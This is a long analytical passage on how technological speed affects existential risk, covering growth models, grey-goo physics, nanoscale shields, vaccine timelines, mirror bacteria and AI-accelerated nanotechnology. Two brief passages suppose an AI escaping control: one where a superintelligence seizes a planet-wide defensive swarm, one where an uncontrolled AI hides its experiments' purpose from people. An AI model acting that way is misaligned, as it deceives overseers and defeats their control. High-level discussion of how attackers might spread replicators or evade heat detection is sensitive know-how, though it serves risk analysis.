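The starting danger in this example is unrealistically high, but the contrast would be the same if it were a thousand times lower. Faster technology removed the world's chance of survival because protection didn't speed up with it. For replicators, the part of protection that improves only with calendar time might be inspection agreements, trust between governments, or the physical spread of a shield. The example is a continuous version of the case in which offence becomes ten times faster and defence only twice as fast.

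### When richer societies buy more safety

The simplest model doesn't explain why the world should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, with little defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". An earlier paper, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), offered an economic explanation, which is that existential risk may rise and then fall as societies grow, because people become able to destroy themselves before they are rich enough to spend much on safety.

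In the 2024 version, a planner decides each year how much of the possible consumption to give up for safety. This can mean paying for protection or doing without a dangerous technology. If $x$ is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep, the yearly danger is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly technology raises the danger, $\beta$ measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it, and $\bar{\delta}$ sets its overall level. The model requires $\beta$ to be larger than $\alpha$, so a society that stopped raising its consumption and put all further gains into safety would become safer over time. If $\beta$ is not larger, nobody can avoid catastrophe without giving up almost everything.

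Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if people also value extra consumption less as they get richer, and this value falls quickly enough. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly it falls, and must be greater than 1. Economists' estimates are often between 1 and 2. When $\gamma$ is high enough, a rich society gains so little from more consumption that it prefers to spend on safety, and the danger eventually falls even though each new technology would by itself have raised it.

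Faster progress helps here because people become rich enough to want strict safety policies sooner, and the prospect of a better future gives them a stronger reason to protect it now. This works even if the planner doesn't care much about distant generations.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 2, $\gamma$ at 1.5 and growth at 2% a year. In this simulation, the danger is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall around the middle of this century, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

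A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip just ten years of fairly low danger. The leap would not be worth making if it required building a superintelligence with more than about a 1% chance of ending humanity. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would be worth far more, because it would at least halve the cumulative hazard and so raise the chance of survival from 65% to 80% or more.

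So even a model designed to include the benefits of speed gives only a weak reason to rush a risky AI for a single leap in progress. The reason is stronger if a controlled superintelligence would permanently speed up everything, or if the world is about to enter a much more dangerous period, as Bostrom expects with replicators.

### Risky experiments in the growth models

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, the danger that comes from making progress rather than from having a technology. They include it by multiplying the yearly danger by $\dot{A}^{\zeta}$, the speed of progress raised to the power $\zeta$. If policy doesn't change, the total danger of getting from one level of technology to another is then proportional to $\dot{A}^{\zeta - 1}$.

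With $\zeta = 1$, the speed cancels out, as it did with the laboratory tests. With $\zeta = 2$, going ten times faster multiplies the total danger of making the same progress by ten. This might happen if a few inspectors had to watch many experiments at once, or if experiments interfered with one another. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the same speedup cuts the total danger to less than a third.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner place the economist Charles Jones's work in the neutral case. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress for economic growth and when they should stop because of existential risk. In a model of this kind, stopping at some level of technology can be best, but the speed of getting there doesn't affect the total danger. A slowdown only postpones the later experiments that a permanent halt would avoid.

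Faster progress looks safer again if an ideal planner decides how much to spend on safety. It raises the danger in each year, so the planner spends more on safety that year. Once people have started making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces the total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$. With the values in the simulation, that limit is 5 instead of 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against taking this too seriously. Their formula assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment going on at the time. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories might have released one, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory needs its own set of. Nanotechnology would involve both kinds of protection, since one active shield could protect against escapes from anywhere, but every sealed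 laboratory would need its own walls and sensors.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

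A made-up example shows how such a best speed arises. Suppose that at today's pace state risk contributes 0.10 to the cumulative hazard and transition risk 0.01, and that $\zeta$ is 2. At ten times today's pace, state risk contributes 0.01 and transition risk 0.10, so the total is still 0.11. The best speed is about 3.2 times today's, where each contributes about 0.03 and the total is 0.06. Someone in this world would be right to want faster progress but oppose a tenfold acceleration.

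2PM draws a much stronger lesson than the 2024 paper supports, claiming that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions and that people can outrun risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their main result. They also say that their work is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways progress makes the world they model safer.

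### Models in which speed does less good

The assumption of an ideal planner is a poor fit for replicators, because rich countries might spend heavily on safety and still lose everything to a single attacker. Fear of other countries can also keep dangerous research going. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, one commenter objects that states, however rich they are, may fund war and risky technology to avoid being conquered.

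Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competitors who divide their resources between speed and safety. They conclude that the risk depends on market structure, available resources and institutions as well as technology. If replicator research became such a race, wealth alone would not make the competitors careful.

Even with a planner, growth may not bring safety. Aschenbrenner accepted in 2020 that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and research soon runs into diminishing returns. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes such a scenario, in which transformative AI speeds up growth but doesn't reduce existential risk. In one version, the yearly danger of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it keeps rising as the economy grows. If the danger starts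 at zero, doubling the growth rate would cut by about 29% the time until humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct.

This doesn't contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem. Extinction is certain in that world at any positive growth rate, so speed affects only when it happens, which people alive today have good reason to care about. Timing matters in the window example too. Accelerating all progress equally brings the danger forward by 18 years, so an elderly person who would have died before year 20 gains nothing from the shorter window and faces a new danger.

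Delay also postpones medical progress, which is its main drawback in Bostrom's timing model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes both effects in a model of population growth. A time of perils adds a yearly chance of dying from unnatural causes, while a pause in science slows the fall in ordinary death rates. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous the time of perils is, and nobody knows how dangerous nanoreplicators would make it.

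Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model has only one kind of technology, which is its most important limitation for nanotechnology. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that they study the speed of technology, but people can also choose its direction. In Gan's own model, an AI company can move computing power from its customers to safety research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is again assumed to be 75%, doing this early enough cuts it to 51% without delaying any advance in AI capability. The customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services.

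The window formula allows a similar choice between speeding up defence and slowing offence. Suppose AI has made both kinds of nanotechnology research ten times faster, and a government then moves resources from other work until defence is 15 times faster. The shield arrives in year 4 instead of year 5, and the window shrinks from three years to two. If offence were instead slowed to five times faster and defence stayed at ten, replicators would arrive in year 4 and the shield in year 5. The window would then be only one year, even though research overall would be slower.

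## How quickly defences could be built and deployed

The formula for the vulnerability window included two years for deploying a finished shield, on the assumption that AI couldn't shorten that time. The actual time would depend on how fast a dangerous replicator spreads, how soon people notice it, how many defensive machines are already in place, and how long governments take to release them. Nobody can measure any of this for machines that don't exist, but physics sets some limits, and medicine has measured times for a similar task. Unless otherwise stated, the AI in this section is under human control.

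### How fast replicators could eat the biosphere

Drexler warned in 1986 that replicators might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, made the first systematic attempt to check this. ("Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem.) He started with the smallest machine he thought could feed on living things. It would have about 70 million atoms and be about the size of the smallest viable cells.

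If nothing gets in their way, the total mass of the replicators after time $t$ is

$$M(t) = M_0\,e^{t/\tau},$$

where $M_0$ is the mass of the first one and $\tau$ is the copying time. Turning all the carbon in living things into replicators would take about 76 copying times. Drexler had calculated that a molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, and at that rate the biosphere would last 21 hours. Freitas thought a stripped-down replicator might manage 100 seconds, which gives about two hours. He considered one second probably unachievable, because arms moving that fast would overheat and make mistakes.

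Replicators drifting on the wind at about 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site. An attacker who first spread them over 10,000 sites would cut that to six hours, so distance protects people much better from an accident than from a planned attack. A shortage of raw materials could also slow replicators down. Existing designs for nanomachines need more sulphur than living things contain, which might slow copying by a factor of up to 41, though a careful designer could use less of the scarce elements.

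The limit that matters most is heat. Building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, according to an estimate Drexler made for processes whose designers aren't trying to save energy. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by warming up and radiating more of it into space. In the last doubling, the replicators eat the remaining half of the biosphere, and the shortest time this can take is

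$$t_{\text{last}} = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2\varepsilon\sigma T^4 - P_{\text{sun}}}.$$

Here $E$ is the heat released in that doubling and $P_{\text{sun}}$ is the heat arriving from the Sun. The first term in the denominator is the heat that an Earth of radius $R$ radiates at temperature $T$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how well the surface radiates and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. A hotter Earth radiates more, so replicators that let it heat up can finish sooner.

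The table converts some of the results into everyday units for three levels of waste heat. The model Earth starts at 8 °C, colder than the real one, because the model leaves out greenhouse gases.

| Average temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
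| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The top left figure is the basis for Freitas's best-known conclusion, that replicators which warm the Earth by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would be easier to detect because they would give off more heat. Replicators slow enough to avoid detectable warming would take many years, and might have to eat between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year just to outpace regrowth.

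In a middle case, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds warm the Earth to 27 °C. They reach the heat limit after eating only 0.001% of the biosphere, and then take about seven months to eat the rest. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined, and that effective defences could follow quickly.

The programmer Hal Finney found Freitas's physics useful but his conclusion unconvincing. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) points out that the 20 months apply only to replicators that hold back to stay hidden, and that people would surely notice the destruction of New York without temperature readings. He thinks the seven-month case is more plausible, but it assumes that replicators waste energy. By Freitas's own figures, plants release only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. If replicators released 10 megajoules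 per kilogram, seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

Finney's objection is strong, because an attacker who wants to escape notice has every reason to save energy. Defenders would also have less than the full seven months. An Earth averaging 27 °C would itself be a disaster, so they would have to win long before the last doubling. The basic trade-off still holds, however, because at any given efficiency, faster replication produces more heat.

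Some replicators might give much less warning. Freitas's worst case for timing is "gray dust", airborne replicators that use air and sunlight to multiply until they block out the Sun. He calculates that the sky would go dark two days after a single machine was released, ignoring the time needed to spread. Existing instruments would detect the dust when it blocked 1% of sunlight, three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Very sensitive dust monitors might detect it at a hundred-millionth of its final mass, but that would still give only about 14 hours' warning. Once the sky was dark, the dust would run short of light and stop growing exponentially, so defenders could catch up.

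Freitas later found preliminary evidence that diamond-building chemistry may be too unreliable at outdoor temperatures to sustain such replicators, according to *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), an announcement by the Lifeboat Foundation, which promotes defences against global catastrophes.

### What an active shield would have to do

Drexler wanted a shield that would automatically sense, assess and act on threats. His example was a space system that would fire only at a mass missile launch by either side. No general could aim it, so it would protect both sides without threatening either. A shield against replicators would also have to work automatically, but against targets smaller than a cell, everywhere on Earth, without harming the living things around them.

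To detect replicators, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* recommends infrared satellites that watch the whole Earth for unexplained hot spots, along with direct sampling of soil, sea and air as nanotechnology advances. People could build the satellites with ordinary technology long before the first assembler exists. But heat may give a late warning. An infestation covering the sea floor would produce noticeable warmth only when it weighed about 20,000 tonnes, with about 20 million replicators on every square metre, roughly as many as the natural cells in the lowest millimetre of water.

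Sampling could find replicators sooner, but the sampler has to tell them from bacteria, viruses, pollen and dust. The quantity of material needed for monitoring isn't the obstacle. Freitas calculated that inspecting every cell of every plant, animal and other complex organism once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would take about $10^{21}$ monitoring machines. They would fill less than half an Olympic swimming pool and use about 10 gigawatts, around a thousandth of the power people use.

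Accuracy might limit the shield. There are about $3\times10^{26}$ such cells, so monitors that wrongly raised the alarm only once in a trillion inspections would still raise about ten million false alarms a second. If each false alarm destroyed one cell, the yearly loss would be no more than the cells of a few human bodies. If each one summoned large numbers of defenders to the area, the shield would constantly be attacking the biosphere. A safe shield would therefore need a second check before any large response, which would take time.

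Destroying the replicators is partly a question of numbers. If a defender takes a time $t_d$ to find and disable one replicator, defenders can stop a population of total mass $M_r$ from growing when their own mass is at least

$$M_d = \frac{t_d}{\tau}\,M_r.$$

If replicators copy themselves every 1,000 seconds and defenders need ten seconds for each kill, the defenders need only 1% of the replicators' mass. If each kill takes an hour, mostly spent searching, they need 3.6 times the replicators' mass. Better search software could therefore matter more than better weapons, and AI could plausibly improve that software.

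A clever attacker would let the replicators multiply quietly, then have them all stop copying and start destroying at once. Freitas lists three advantages that defenders have while the replicators are multiplying. They can stockpile machines in advance, their machines can fight without having to copy themselves, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the stockpile remains a full advantage. He therefore wants constant surveillance, so that defenders can strike while the replicators are still multiplying.

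His remedy for grey dust would take a lot of preparation. Defenders would release 88 kilograms of non-replicating machines from each of a million sites, about one per town. The machines would carry a fine net around the planet and sweep the air in about 24 hours. Since the sky could go dark three and a half hours after the first sign, all million sites would need their stocks beforehand. People would also have to inspect birds, each of which might carry about 40 replicators in its lungs and air sacs.

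Finney thinks Freitas treats detection as the difficult part and assumes that the rest is easy. He also sees a mismatch between defenders whose machines can inspect every cell on the planet and attackers whose machines use energy less efficiently than grass. Finney argues that by the time anyone could build a shield that capable, grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over. Freitas does assume that the two sides have equal technology when he lists the defenders' advantages, and the vulnerability window is the period when that assumption fails.

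In *The Superswarm Option* (Marlow, 2004), an appendix to a thriller about nanotechnology, the novelist John Robert Marlow argues that any defence that has to travel to an outbreak will arrive too late. Bombing the outbreak might scatter a few surviving replicators, which would start new outbreaks elsewhere. The defenders would therefore have to be everywhere already, including under the sea and deep underground. He proposes a "superswarm" whose members constantly signal to their neighbours that all is well, so that silence triggers a counterattack. The swarm would have no central command that an enemy could capture.

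Marlow rejects Drexler's shields because he thinks they would require an infallible artificial intelligence, which may never exist. But the swarm he proposes copies itself, covers the planet and launches attacks autonomously. He admits that nobody could stop a large-scale malfunction, because it would begin everywhere at once. Bill Joy had a similar fear about shields. Without a central command, the swarm is harder to hijack but also harder for its owners to switch off.

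This is a particular worry if people lose control of AI, because a superintelligence that took over a planet-wide fleet of machines able to enter any living cell would have a weapon already in place. Anyone who doubts that people will keep control of AI has a reason to prefer satellites, sampling stations and locked stockpiles, even if these respond more slowly.

War could also interrupt the work. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, another contribution to the discussion Finney started, argues that machines fighting at the nanoscale would come late in the development of nanotechnology, after better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons. People would have to survive those weapons before they needed Freitas's nets. If so, governments would be negotiating over the shield during an arms race.

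Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, compares his proposed defence to fire services. A kitchen has an extinguisher, a hotel has sprinklers, and thousands of firefighters and fleets of aircraft respond to a forest fire. Laws ban the most dangerous materials, but people still prepare for arson. The comparison supports a layered defence in which small, local responses come first and false alarms do little damage. It is less reassuring about the worst case, because an uncontrolled forest fire eventually runs out of forest or is put out by rain, while a replicator that can eat any living thing may face no similar limit.

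### Factories against replicators

Drexler expected defenders to use replicators of their own. In 2005, when his book came out, Ray Kurzweil still worried that people who gave up self-replicating machines would have no defence against hostile ones. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog from that year, argues that it would be better to build defenders in factories. Red blood cells are a natural example, since they can't copy themselves and are made in the bone marrow.

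A factory built in advance could produce defensive machines faster than self-copying could. Suppose a machine's working parts take half an hour to make, and the equipment it needs to copy itself takes another half hour. Starting from one machine that doubles every hour, defenders would need 30 hours to get a billion. A factory that already had a billion tiny constructors could make that many in the first half hour. Its machines would be simpler, and they could start fighting immediately.

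The advantage is temporary, because a factory of fixed size makes the same number of defenders every hour while a replicating population keeps doubling. In this example, the factory would make two billion defenders an hour. After about 36 hours, hostile replicators that started from one machine and doubled hourly would outnumber all the defenders the factory had made. If they doubled every 1,000 seconds, this would take only nine and a half hours.

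Better defenders extend the deadline only a little. If each one could destroy a thousand replicators instead of one, the deadline would move from nine and a half hours to a little over twelve. Finding the outbreak three hours earlier would help about as much.

*On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* suggests that in larger outbreaks, the factory could first make more constructors and then switch to making defenders. A constructor that gets its instructions and materials from the factory is simpler than a free-living replicator, so it should take less time to copy. Factories could also share information about the dangerous replicators by radio, which single nanomachines are too small to do. The post treats travel time as a minor delay and suggests scattering factories throughout the environment to reduce it.

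This is a convincing case that a defence needn't copy itself in the wild, which removes much of the danger in Marlow's proposal. Such a defence works for a small outbreak that people find within hours, near an existing factory. An outbreak in an ocean or a remote forest may meet neither condition. Like Drexler's shields, the factories couldn't be built until the first assembler existed.

### Whether attack keeps its lead

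Yudkowsky claimed that, historically, a defence has usually required more sophisticated technology than the attack it stops. His examples are about whether the attack or the defence came first, and they don't show whether attackers keep their lead. The AI governance researchers Garfinkel and Dafoe studied that second question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), asking who benefits when both sides put more resources into the same contest.

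In two models, one of land invasion and one of software hacking, more investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. A small army can't guard a long border, so an invader can find a gap. If both armies grow enough, the defender can guard every stretch, leaving no gap for even a larger invading force. In hacking, if both sides search a program only briefly, each finds a few weaknesses, mostly different ones, so the defender leaves most of those the attacker found unrepaired. As both search more thoroughly, the defender eventually finds and repairs nearly everything the attacker could use.

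A made-up example shows the pattern. Suppose a shield has ten weaknesses, each side finds each of them with probability $p$, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker succeeds if at least one of the weaknesses it finds has escaped the defender, which happens with probability

$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-p)\bigr)^{10}.$$

| Chance that each side finds a given weakness | Chance that the attack succeeds |
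|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The shield would become much less safe if AI raised both sides from the second row to the third, but much safer if it raised them to the fifth. A moderate speedup for everyone could therefore be worse than none, while a very large one could be better than either. This gives some support to Bostrom, who has in mind a superintelligence rather than just a better engineering tool.

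It also helps if the defender has more resources than the attacker. If the defender finds 99% of the weaknesses and the attacker only 10%, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. That fits Drexler's hope that a leading group could build the shield before anyone caught up. But a 1% chance of failure is still high for a shield over the whole biosphere.

Yudkowsky can be right about the early period and Garfinkel and Dafoe about the later one. Attackers lead while both sides are inexperienced, and the vulnerability window lasts until defenders catch up. But defenders catch up in the example only because the number of weaknesses is fixed. Engineers who add new functions to a shield also add new weaknesses, and attackers can invent new replicators as well as search for existing weaknesses. The models also leave out the time needed to install a repair everywhere, which could be most of the delay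 for machines spread through soil and sea.

### What the first COVID-19 vaccines show about timing

The closest measured case is in biology, where people have had to fight replicators such as viruses and bacteria quickly. One unusually well-documented example is the COVID-19 vaccine that the American company Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners chose a vaccine design two days later.

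| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| Making the first doses and preparing the trial | 13 January – 16 March 2020 | 9 weeks |
| Human trials, up to the first result on effectiveness | 16 March – 16 November 2020 | 8 months |
| Final data, review and US authorisation | 16 November – 18 December 2020 | 1 month |
| Distribution of all COVID-19 vaccines, until half the world had a first dose | December 2020 – about November 2021 | 11 months |

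If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, Americans would have got it after 340 days instead of 342. Most of the time went on work that depended on people and physical sites. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease, a wait that faster AI wouldn't have shortened. The first result was based on 95 cases, 90 of them among people who had received a placebo.

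The design took only two days because scientists had spent decades learning to use messenger RNA in medicines, and some had already worked out how to stabilise the same kind of protein in a related coronavirus. A capable AI might have shortened that earlier research by years. Drexler's design-ahead would similarly save time on a shield, at least for the parts that people can develop before assemblers exist.

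Governments could also have moved faster by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers early in 2020, or by offering the vaccine more widely before the main trial ended. They judged the risk to volunteers and to public trust too great. In an outbreak of replicators they would probably accept much more risk, but they would also be releasing defensive machines into every ecosystem, and those would be harder to recall than a batch of vaccine.

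Since 2020, AI and related software have mostly shortened the early stages. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins in minutes or hours, a task that once took laboratories months or years. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu and elsewhere described LinearDesign, software that found a stable RNA sequence for the coronavirus's spike protein in 11 minutes. In mice, some of its designs raised antibody levels up to 128-fold compared with a standard method. More stable RNA might also simplify distribution, since the first RNA vaccines needed freezers.

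AI can help with the paperwork of trials too. Pfizer reported that machine-learning software helped it prepare the data from its COVID-19 trial for review within 22 hours, saving about a month. That is much longer than the two days spent on design. But Pfizer still had to recruit volunteers, wait, and watch for side effects.

Distribution depended even more on factors other than intelligence. A year after the first vaccinations, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and many people who could get a vaccine refused it. Distribution also slowed the eradication of smallpox. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977, ten years after governments began a serious worldwide campaign.

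Based on these timings, two years seems a reasonable guess for deploying a shield if governments agree and manufacturing goes well, and an optimistic one otherwise. Superintelligence would probably shorten deployment mainly by improving preparation. It could plan the trials, design machines that need less testing, and find arrangements that governments would accept. Testing whether the shield harms a forest's seedlings in all four seasons would still take a year.

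### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms use the same set. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least ten years and a lot of money. Some of them had wanted to make mirror cells before they looked into the dangers.

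Adamala and colleagues doubted that natural defences would work against mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise and break down invaders with molecules that have to fit their targets, and many of these wouldn't fit a mirror cell. The viruses and many of the microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The researchers couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

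They were also pessimistic about artificial defences. Doctors might be able to treat some patients with suitable antibiotics, and farmers might protect some crops. But nobody could treat every wild plant and animal, and there would be no practical way to remove the bacteria once they had spread through soil and water. Safety features built into the bacteria might fail, or somebody might remove them. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with such features, unless strong evidence showed they would be safe.

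This warning counts against Freitas's expectation in 2006 that defences like those people already use against harmful organisms would work at least as well against artificial replicators. It comes from specialists considering a replicator much closer to known biology, and they don't think defenders could keep up with it outside hospitals and farms. Even with a treatment that works, most of the work of protecting the biosphere would remain.

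The warning rests on inference because no mirror bacteria exist to test, and scientists disagree about how well they would compete for food or infect a host. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still a very long way off and that research on the molecules, which might lead to long-lasting medicines, should continue. Adamala and colleagues also want most of that research to continue. Much of the disagreement is about how far research should be allowed to go towards a living mirror cell.

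The policy response has focused so far on prevention. Scientists, funders and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. These recommendations don't bind governments, but experts began organising restraint within months of the warning and years before anyone could build a mirror organism. It helped that the researchers best placed to build one were among those asking for the limit.

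In 2000, Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves outside a laboratory, with computer simulations still allowed. Such a moratorium can delay the arrival of dangerous replicators while work on defences continues, though it is much less effective against someone who wants a weapon than against scientists who don't.

### Where nanomachines differ from germs

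Defences against nanomachines may take longer than the vaccine timings. A vaccine trains an immune system that every patient already has, but a shield would have to supply the whole immune system. People can slow a virus by staying at home, but trees can't avoid a replicator that drifts on the wind. Epidemics also leave survivors who are harder to infect again, while a machine that takes its victims apart for carbon would leave nobody to become immune.

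They may be too pessimistic in other ways. A replicator made of diamond or sapphire would look very different from any living cell, so monitors might identify it more easily than doctors identify a new virus. It would not have been refined by a billion years of evolution, and its designers might leave weaknesses that all the copies share. Defensive machines that stay out of human bodies might need less medical testing, though they would still need ecological tests.

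Manufacturing could also be much faster. Vaccine makers spent most of 2021 trying to produce enough doses, while molecular factories could double their own capacity in hours. Most of the remaining delay would then come from testing the shield, getting governments to agree to it, and delivering it to places without stockpiles.

Mirror bacteria may arrive before nanoreplicators. Their builders would have a working design to copy in mirror image, because ordinary bacteria already live and multiply outdoors, whereas nobody has a working design for a free-living nanoreplicator. If mirror bacteria came first, people would have to face them without the factories and nanoscale monitors that Freitas's defences require.

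## How far AI could speed up molecular nanotechnology

Nobody has a working design for an assembler, so an AI that is good at design could help. People would also have to choose a route to the assembler, simulate the parts, plan and run experiments, and use each set of tools to build the next. AI has sped up some of these steps enormously and others hardly at all, and how soon molecular nanotechnology arrives will depend largely on the slow ones.

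Because the chemistry is the same whoever controls the AI, an uncontrolled AI might design molecules just as well as a controlled one, but it would probably have to hide the purpose of its experiments from people.

### Choosing a route and designing the parts

Researchers can lose years by taking the wrong route. Moriarty's ten months on diamond went badly partly because the microscope's tip was hard to repair. Whenever the atoms at its end moved out of place, the researchers had to take the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. An AI could read everything chemists have published about each route, but problems like this often don't appear in print until somebody has run into them.

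AI might speed up molecular nanotechnology more by supplying cheap labour than by improving judgement. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin guessed that only $10–100 million a year went on work well aimed at advanced nanotechnology, most of it with microscopes. He had the impression that most scientists in the relevant fields had never heard of advanced nanotechnology as a goal. Companies have little reason to fund the first few steps, which would have few commercial uses. If AI systems become cheap and capable researchers, a government could try several routes at once.

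AI could start speeding up nanotechnology well before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk on advanced AI, Drexler (2018) described research and development as a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks that AI can take over piece by piece. On this view, the speedup could be large without any single system having broad goals of its own. People would still decide what to work on, and Drexler worried more about their decisions than about the AI's.

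AI has made the most progress in designing proteins. Programs newer than AlphaFold can find a protein sequence that should produce a desired shape or function. In *Nature* in 2025, Pacesa and colleagues described BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target, without screening thousands of candidates. In *Science* the same year, Lauko and colleagues designed enzymes from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps. The enzymes' real structures matched the designs to within a tenth of a nanometre.

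AI can also design things that copy themselves, in a limited sense. In a 2025 preprint, King and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria. About 300 designs produced 16 working viruses. All were variations on a natural virus, and each can multiply only inside a bacterium that supplies the machinery to copy it.

The enzymes are progress along the protein route that Drexler proposed in 1981, because an enzyme holds molecules in position while they react. But each enzyme performs a single reaction on any suitable molecule that drifts into it, whereas an assembler would have to follow instructions and put different parts in different places.

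AlphaFold's success may also be hard to repeat with rigid machines. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had spent some fifty years determining. Researchers have so far run only hundreds of trials with rigid molecular tools. A very capable AI might need far fewer examples, but someone would still have to collect some.

Machines may be easier to design once chemists can make rigid parts for them. Snodin suggests that very stiff machines could be more predictable than the floppy ones that come first. An engineer designing a large, slow-moving gear can often treat its atoms as balls joined by springs and ignore how the bonds form. AI could therefore do much of what Drexler called design-ahead, though that wouldn't bring the first assembler any closer.

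### The limits of simulation

To predict whether a tool will leave its carbon atoms behind, a chemist has to calculate how the electrons behave. The equations are well known, but nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations. The computing time for the most common method grows roughly as $n^3$, where $n$ is the size of the system. With a more accurate standard method, it grows as $n^7$. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle a system 100 times larger with the first method, but only about seven times larger with the second.

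In *For FAI*, an online discussion of AI and nanotechnology, someone who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living doubts that a lack of intelligence is all that stops people from making an assembler out of a few bottles of ordinary chemicals. He compares the task to building a chosen Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. The comparison is too pessimistic about proteins, which fold themselves into precise shapes in water, but it is fairer for rigid machines, whose parts wouldn't move into place on their own.

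AI can save some of this computing time by learning from the results of many calculations and estimating new ones. In 2025, Levine and colleagues released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million calculations that took about six billion hours of processor time. Models trained on such data can estimate the forces between atoms about 10,000 times faster than the original method, so chemists can simulate much larger systems over much longer periods. However, the models also reproduce the original method's errors.

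The experiments in Ottawa show why small errors in calculation matter. Blue and colleagues' first tool left its carbon pair on bare silicon only about half the time. They calculated that breaking the carbon pair's bond to the tool would take 5.213 electronvolts, and breaking its bond to the silicon would take 5.184. The difference is about half a percent, smaller than the usual error in such calculations. They say this small difference made the result difficult to predict.

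For the redesigned tool, the calculated strength of the bond to the carbon pair was 5.488 electronvolts, making the difference about ten times larger. The researchers expected this tool to pull out silicon, and it did. Calculation predicted the outcome well when the difference was large, but only an experiment could determine the outcome when it was small. Better simulations would leave fewer such close cases, which could make many experiments unnecessary.

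### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Self-driving laboratories combine robots with software that decides what to try next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle. The system represents what it knows, selects an experiment, turns it into instructions for the machines, runs it, analyses the result, updates its knowledge and starts again. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the selection step as choosing the experiment with the highest value of

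$$\mathbb{E}[U] + \eta I - \lambda C - \kappa R.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the expected usefulness of the result itself, $I$ is the expected gain in knowledge, $C$ is the cost and $R$ is the risk. The Greek letters are the weights on the last three. A laboratory that cares only about immediate results will keep repeating what already works. Giving more weight to $I$ leads it to try some experiments that are likely to fail.

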